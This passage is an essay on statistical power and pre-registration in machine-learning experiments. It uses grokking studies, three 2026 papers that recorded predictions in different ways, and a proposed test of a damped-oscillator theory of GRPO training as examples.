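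Estimating the standard deviation from the same runs adds about two seeds to the number needed. With 25 seeds, an average that differs from 2,100 steps by more than about 147 would count against the theory. The smallest departure the researcher could reliably detect is about 16% with ten seeds and at least 29% with three. Detecting a departure of 5% instead of 10% would take 100 seeds.

The standard deviation is itself uncertain. A standard deviation of 374 from ten seeds is compatible with a true value from about 257 to 683, so the researcher might need as few as 12 seeds or as many as 83. In another batch of ten runs with the same settings, Truong and colleagues found an average of 1,840 steps and a standard deviation of only 215, which would require 11 seeds. A cautious researcher plans for the larger standard deviation. The number of seeds also depends on which quantity the theory predicts.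 In the second batch, the delay after memorization averaged 1,000 steps with a standard deviation of 186. That spread is smaller in steps but larger relative to the average, so detecting a 10% departure would take 28 seeds.

This calculation treats the prediction as exact. If the prediction depends on a constant calibrated on other runs, the calibration adds an error of its own. When both sets of runs are equally noisy, the requirement becomes

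$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{calibration}}} \le \frac{1}{25}$$

With ten calibration runs, no number of new seeds is enough, because 1/10 already exceeds 1/25. With 50 calibration runs, at least 50 new seeds are needed. The two-constant formula for the grokking delay was calibrated on ten runs, so no number of new seeds at one new setting could have reliably shown that it was 10% off.

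A result that doesn't contradict the theory may still be weak evidence for it, since three noisy runs will rarely contradict a prediction, even a wrong one. To claim agreement within 10%, a researcher can require the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within 10% of the prediction. If the prediction is exactly right, 28 seeds give an 80% chance of meeting this requirement.

### Choices that act as hidden parameters

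Defining grokking already involves several choices. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, a run counts as having memorized when it reaches 99% accuracy on the training data, and as having generalized when it reaches 98% on unseen data. The second threshold is lower so that runs that stayed just above 98% for many passes through the data wouldn't count as grokking. The paper discloses this and also reports results with matching thresholds, which is the right way to handle it, but the lower threshold still means that some runs with a delay are counted as having none.

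They also count a model size as grokking only if all ten seeds show a delay, so whether a size counts depends on how many seeds they run. If 90% of runs at some size show a delay, that size meets this criterion 73% of the time with three seeds but only 35% with ten.

They used fitted curves to predict that no model of any size would grok consistently once the modulus exceeded about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. They then found five cases of consistent grokking at moduli of 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The five cases contradict the central estimate but fall within the interval, and any of them could have stopped counting as consistent if one more seed had shown no delay. They describe the prediction as approximate, which is fair, but without a criterion for what would falsify it, we can't tell whether it passed.

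Accuracy is usually checked at intervals. In the second batch from Truong and colleagues, every recorded step is a multiple of 200, which is coarse for a delay of 1,000 steps. Smoothing can also shift the result. If a researcher averages the last five checks and accuracy jumps abruptly from near zero to 100%, the average passes 99% only at the fifth check after the jump, 800 steps later than the first. It passes 50% at the third check, 400 steps later than the first. The shift cancels out of the delay only if training accuracy rises equally abruptly and the researcher smooths it the same way.

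Researchers must also choose which settings to include in a fit. When Truong and colleagues fitted a line to the grokking step against $1/\lambda$, they used weight decays from 0.1 to 1, where every seed grokked. They treated 0.01 and below as too weak for grokking because no run grokked within 15,000 steps. But delays in the other runs suggest that a decay of 0.01 would need more than 100,000 steps, so the theory also predicts no grokking by step 15,000. At a decay of 2, three of ten seeds grokked, after about 43,700 steps on average. The norm hardly changed between memorization and grokking, so their formula predicts almost no delay. That would be right if those seeds memorized just before they grokked, but badly wrong if they memorized early. The fit excludes this setting, so it doesn't test the prediction there.

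Dropping runs that never reach the threshold can reverse a comparison. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks of different depths for up to 400,000 steps. They averaged the delay over only the seeds that grokked, but reported how many didn't.

| Network | Delay for each seed, in steps | Mean of runs that grokked | Median of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
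| 2 layers | 20,000; 26,000; 32,000; 210,000; none | 72,000 | 32,000 |
| 8 layers | 24,000; 28,000; 48,000; none; none | 33,333 | 48,000 |

The deeper network appears to grok more than twice as fast by the mean delay, but it is slower by the median. The median can include the runs that never grokked, because we only need to know that their delays were longer than the others'. Five seeds are too few to settle which network groks faster. Manir and Rupa also compare two activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside a network, and report a shorter average delay for tanh (188,000 steps) than for ReLU (196,800). But only two of the five tanh runs grokked, compared with all five ReLU runs.

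A researcher who can't justify one choice over another can register several and report whether the prediction passes under each combination. Three thresholds, two smoothing windows and two fitting ranges give twelve combinations. If the prediction passes under all twelve, the verdict doesn't depend on which of these options is used. If it passes under only five, the researcher should say so before presenting the best result.

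### Where to record a prediction

Three papers from 2026 recorded their predictions in three different ways, and each reported that an important hypothesis or prediction had failed.

For *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, Cacioli (2026) registered a hypothesis about predictive coding networks on the Open Science Framework, a public registry that keeps its own dates. These networks can refine their internal values through repeated small adjustments. Cacioli predicted that this process would give a better sign of whether a network's answer was right than a single pass through the network. In the first experiments, the process hardly did anything, moving the values by only about one ten-thousandth over 13 steps.

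Cacioli replaced the hypothesis twice and acknowledges that the registration doesn't cover the final claim. This paper has the most reliable date of the three, but that date applies to a hypothesis that Cacioli dropped. Cacioli could have run a short check before registration to see whether the adjustments had any effect.

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, committed predictions to a version-control repository. The study is about detecting hardware errors in matrix multiplication, not training, but its record of predictions is unusually complete. Khosla expected errors to become harder to detect as the sums inside the multiplication grew longer, and said a flat detection rate over a 16-fold range of lengths would falsify this. For one type of error, the rate stayed between 73% and 81% with no trend, which falsified the prediction. Three of the five predictions about length failed,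 but all three came from the same mistaken idea, so they are closer to one failure than to three.

A later set of four predictions could not be tested because they required comparing errors in one input matrix with errors in the other, and Khosla's program introduced errors only into the output. Running the analysis on made-up data first would probably have exposed this. The program also read an infinite error signal as no error, which produced an effect that didn't exist. An audit caught this mistake before publication. Khosla writes that writing down the standard first "does not guarantee the measurement is right".

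The abstract of *Calibrating the Checksum* mentions four failed predictions, but its full table marks five as failed or missed. Readers can notice the difference only because the table lists every prediction. Khosla considers the commit history independent proof of the order of events, but the author controls the commit dates, as in Li and Sreedhar's repository. Immediately uploading the history to an outside archive would give it a date that the author doesn't control.

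*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* kept the records of its predictions locally, with a fingerprint (a hash, or short code calculated from a file's contents) for each file. The main registered prediction was that a group of language models could not settle on a wrong answer once each model read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of its 31 possible sources. The prediction failed. In 1,414 trials, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point. Local records are weak evidence of when a prediction was made, but that matters less here than it would after a success, because nobody has a reason to backdate a prediction that failed. Posting the fingerprint publicly before the experiment is free and gives the file a date without revealing its contents.

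Machine-learning researchers have also tried having reviewers judge the plan before the experiments are run. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021, where reviewers accepted or rejected proposals based on a hypothesis and an experimental design, without results. Researchers ran the experiments after their proposals were accepted. Reviewers can point out a missing control while there is still time to add it, and a negative result doesn't affect acceptance. But the format adds a round of review before the first run, which is a lot of overhead for an experiment that takes an afternoon.

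### Objections to registration

Short runs also make it easier to cheat at registration. A drug trial takes years, but a small network may train in minutes. A researcher can therefore run the experiment privately, register the outcome as a prediction, and then run it again, and readers can't detect this even if the registry is public.

One defence against secret pilot runs is to choose the test settings at random. The researcher registers a formula that covers a wide range of learning rates, weight decays and dataset sizes, along with a rule for turning the next draw of a public lottery into specific settings and seeds. Knowing the results beforehand would then require running most of the range. Pilot runs that the researcher discloses are no problem, since they are a form of calibration. With a fully derived formula, a secret pilot run can't improve the prediction, but the researcher could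 still use it to decide whether to register at all, in which case readers would see only the successes.

Critics can also rightly say that registration does not strengthen a weak theory. Someone could register the prediction that stronger weight decay makes grokking happen sooner, be right, and learn almost nothing, because several theories predict the same. But writing down the rival theories' predictions shows this before anyone uses computing time on the test. Registration helps most when a theory makes a risky prediction and its supporters could otherwise reinterpret a failure.

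A registered plan can also go out of date, as Cacioli's did after the first experiments. Dated amendments like Li and Sreedhar's deal with this, provided nobody claims that the new hypothesis was registered on the original date.

### An untested prediction about GRPO

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a language model writes a group of answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The theory in *Predictable GRPO* treats the average reward like a weight on a spring in a thick fluid:

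$$M\ddot{e} + C\dot{e} + Ke = \text{noise}$$

Here $e$ is the gap between the current reward and its final level, $K$ is the strength of the pull towards that level, $C$ is the damping, and $M$ is the inertia, which comes partly from the optimizer's momentum. The answers come from an older copy of the model, which the computer refreshes every $R$ steps. The pull therefore depends on where the reward was some time ago, like the temperature of a shower with a long pipe, and this weakens the damping:

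$$C = \frac{(1-\mu) - K\eta R}{\eta}$$

where $\mu$ is the momentum setting. When $K\eta R$ exceeds $1-\mu$, the damping becomes negative and any swing in the reward grows. Milder oscillation, with swings that die out, should begin earlier, when the damping ratio $C/(2\sqrt{KM})$ falls below 1.

The researchers tested these predictions only on a toy policy that chooses among eight answers with fixed rewards. They measured $K$ once, in a separate stable run, and used that value, 0.12, for everything else. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.3$ and momentum of $\mu = 0.8$, the damping should vanish at a refresh interval of $R = 0.2/(0.12 \times 0.3)$, or about 5.6 steps. As they lengthened the interval, the reward curve changed from smooth to a single overshoot and then to repeated swings. When they also varied the learning rate, the boundary between smooth and oscillating runs lay almost exactly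 on the line $K\eta R = 1-\mu$ for small learning rates and long intervals.

The agreement is impressive because no fitted constant went into that line, but under the theory oscillation should begin before the line, and swings should grow without limit beyond it. At a learning rate of 0.3, the damping ratio is only 0.56 even with no lag, so there should have been some overshoot at every refresh interval, yet the shortest ones gave smooth curves. No run diverged either. The researchers acknowledge that oscillation began later than predicted and attribute this to their approximation. They attribute the lack of divergence to the reward being unable to rise above that of the best answer. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers had two predicted lines and gave no numerical definition of "oscillatory", so the observed boundary had two chances to fall near a prediction.

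The approximation is also at its weakest near the threshold. It assumes that the lag is much shorter than the time the reward takes to settle, which is about $(1-\mu)/(K\eta)$ steps, but at the threshold the two are equal. The exact answer is easy to find when the pull depends on the reward exactly $R$ steps ago and $R$ is long enough for momentum not to matter. A swing then keeps a constant size when the lag is a quarter of its cycle, which happens at

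$$K\eta R = \frac{\pi}{2}(1-\mu)$$

This is 57% above the published threshold.

The researchers also trained three actual language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on school mathematics problems, using two seeds and a learning rate too low for oscillation. Here they fitted curves to the results. For each averaged reward curve they fitted the starting level, the final level and the speed, and the fits accounted for at least 91% of the variation. Many other formulas for a smooth rise would fit as well. Their formula assumes a damping ratio of exactly 1, although they describe the ratio in these runs as far above 1. If it is, the slow start should last only about ten steps at a typical momentum of 0.9, but the fit allows it to last any length of time.

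One prediction for these models, that the number of answers per group should change the noise but not the average reward curve, needed no fitted constant. The curves for groups of 4 and 16 looked similar, but the researchers set no tolerance for the difference between them. They also count performance on other mathematics tests as support. On one of these tests, the largest model solved 40% of the problems after training with groups of 4 and 31% after training with groups of 16, while seeds differed by less than one percentage point for each group size. If the researchers had set a tolerance of five percentage points in advance, this result would have counted against the prediction.

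A test of the oscillation on a full language model could start with a stable run that refreshes the copy at every step. The researcher measures how many steps the gap takes to shrink to 37% of its size near the final level. If the learning rate and momentum stay the same, the published threshold is that number plus one, so the researcher doesn't have to calculate $K$ separately. If the number is 199, for example, the published formula gives a threshold lag of 200, while the exact calculation, with a small correction for momentum, gives a little over 300.

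The meaning of "lag" needs settling first. In ordinary practice the copy ages from zero to $R$ steps between refreshes, so its average age is about half of $R$, which could double the threshold. To avoid this ambiguity, the computer could always generate answers with the weights from exactly $R$ steps earlier. Three lags would then separate the accounts:

| Lag in steps | Published formula | Same mechanism, exact calculation | Old answers only add noise |
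|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Swings die out | Swings die out | No regular swings |
| 250 | Swings last | Swings die out | No regular swings |
| 400 | Swings last | Swings last | No regular swings |

The length of each swing provides a second check. Near the threshold, it should be between four and five times the lag, or roughly 900 to 1,300 steps here, so each run has to last several thousand steps. The researcher also needs a numerical definition of a lasting swing, such as the reward crossing its final level at least four times, with later swings no smaller than the first.

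A failed prediction would count against the theory only if several other conditions hold. The researchers' language-model runs used clipping, which stops an answer from changing the model further once the answer's probability has changed by more than about 20%. The derivation leaves out clipping, which could suppress the swings, so the test should switch it off. The theory also assumes plain momentum, whereas most language models are trained with Adam. Finally, the pull has to stay roughly constant. In the largest model, a substantial share of questions eventually gave no signal because every answer in the group received the same score. To check for such a change, the researcher could measure the settling time again late in the stable run and declare the test unscoreable if it had changed by more than, say, 20%. If these conditions hold and most seeds still show no lasting swings at a lag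 of 400, the theory's explanation of how lag affects the reward is wrong, and correcting the approximation won't fix it.
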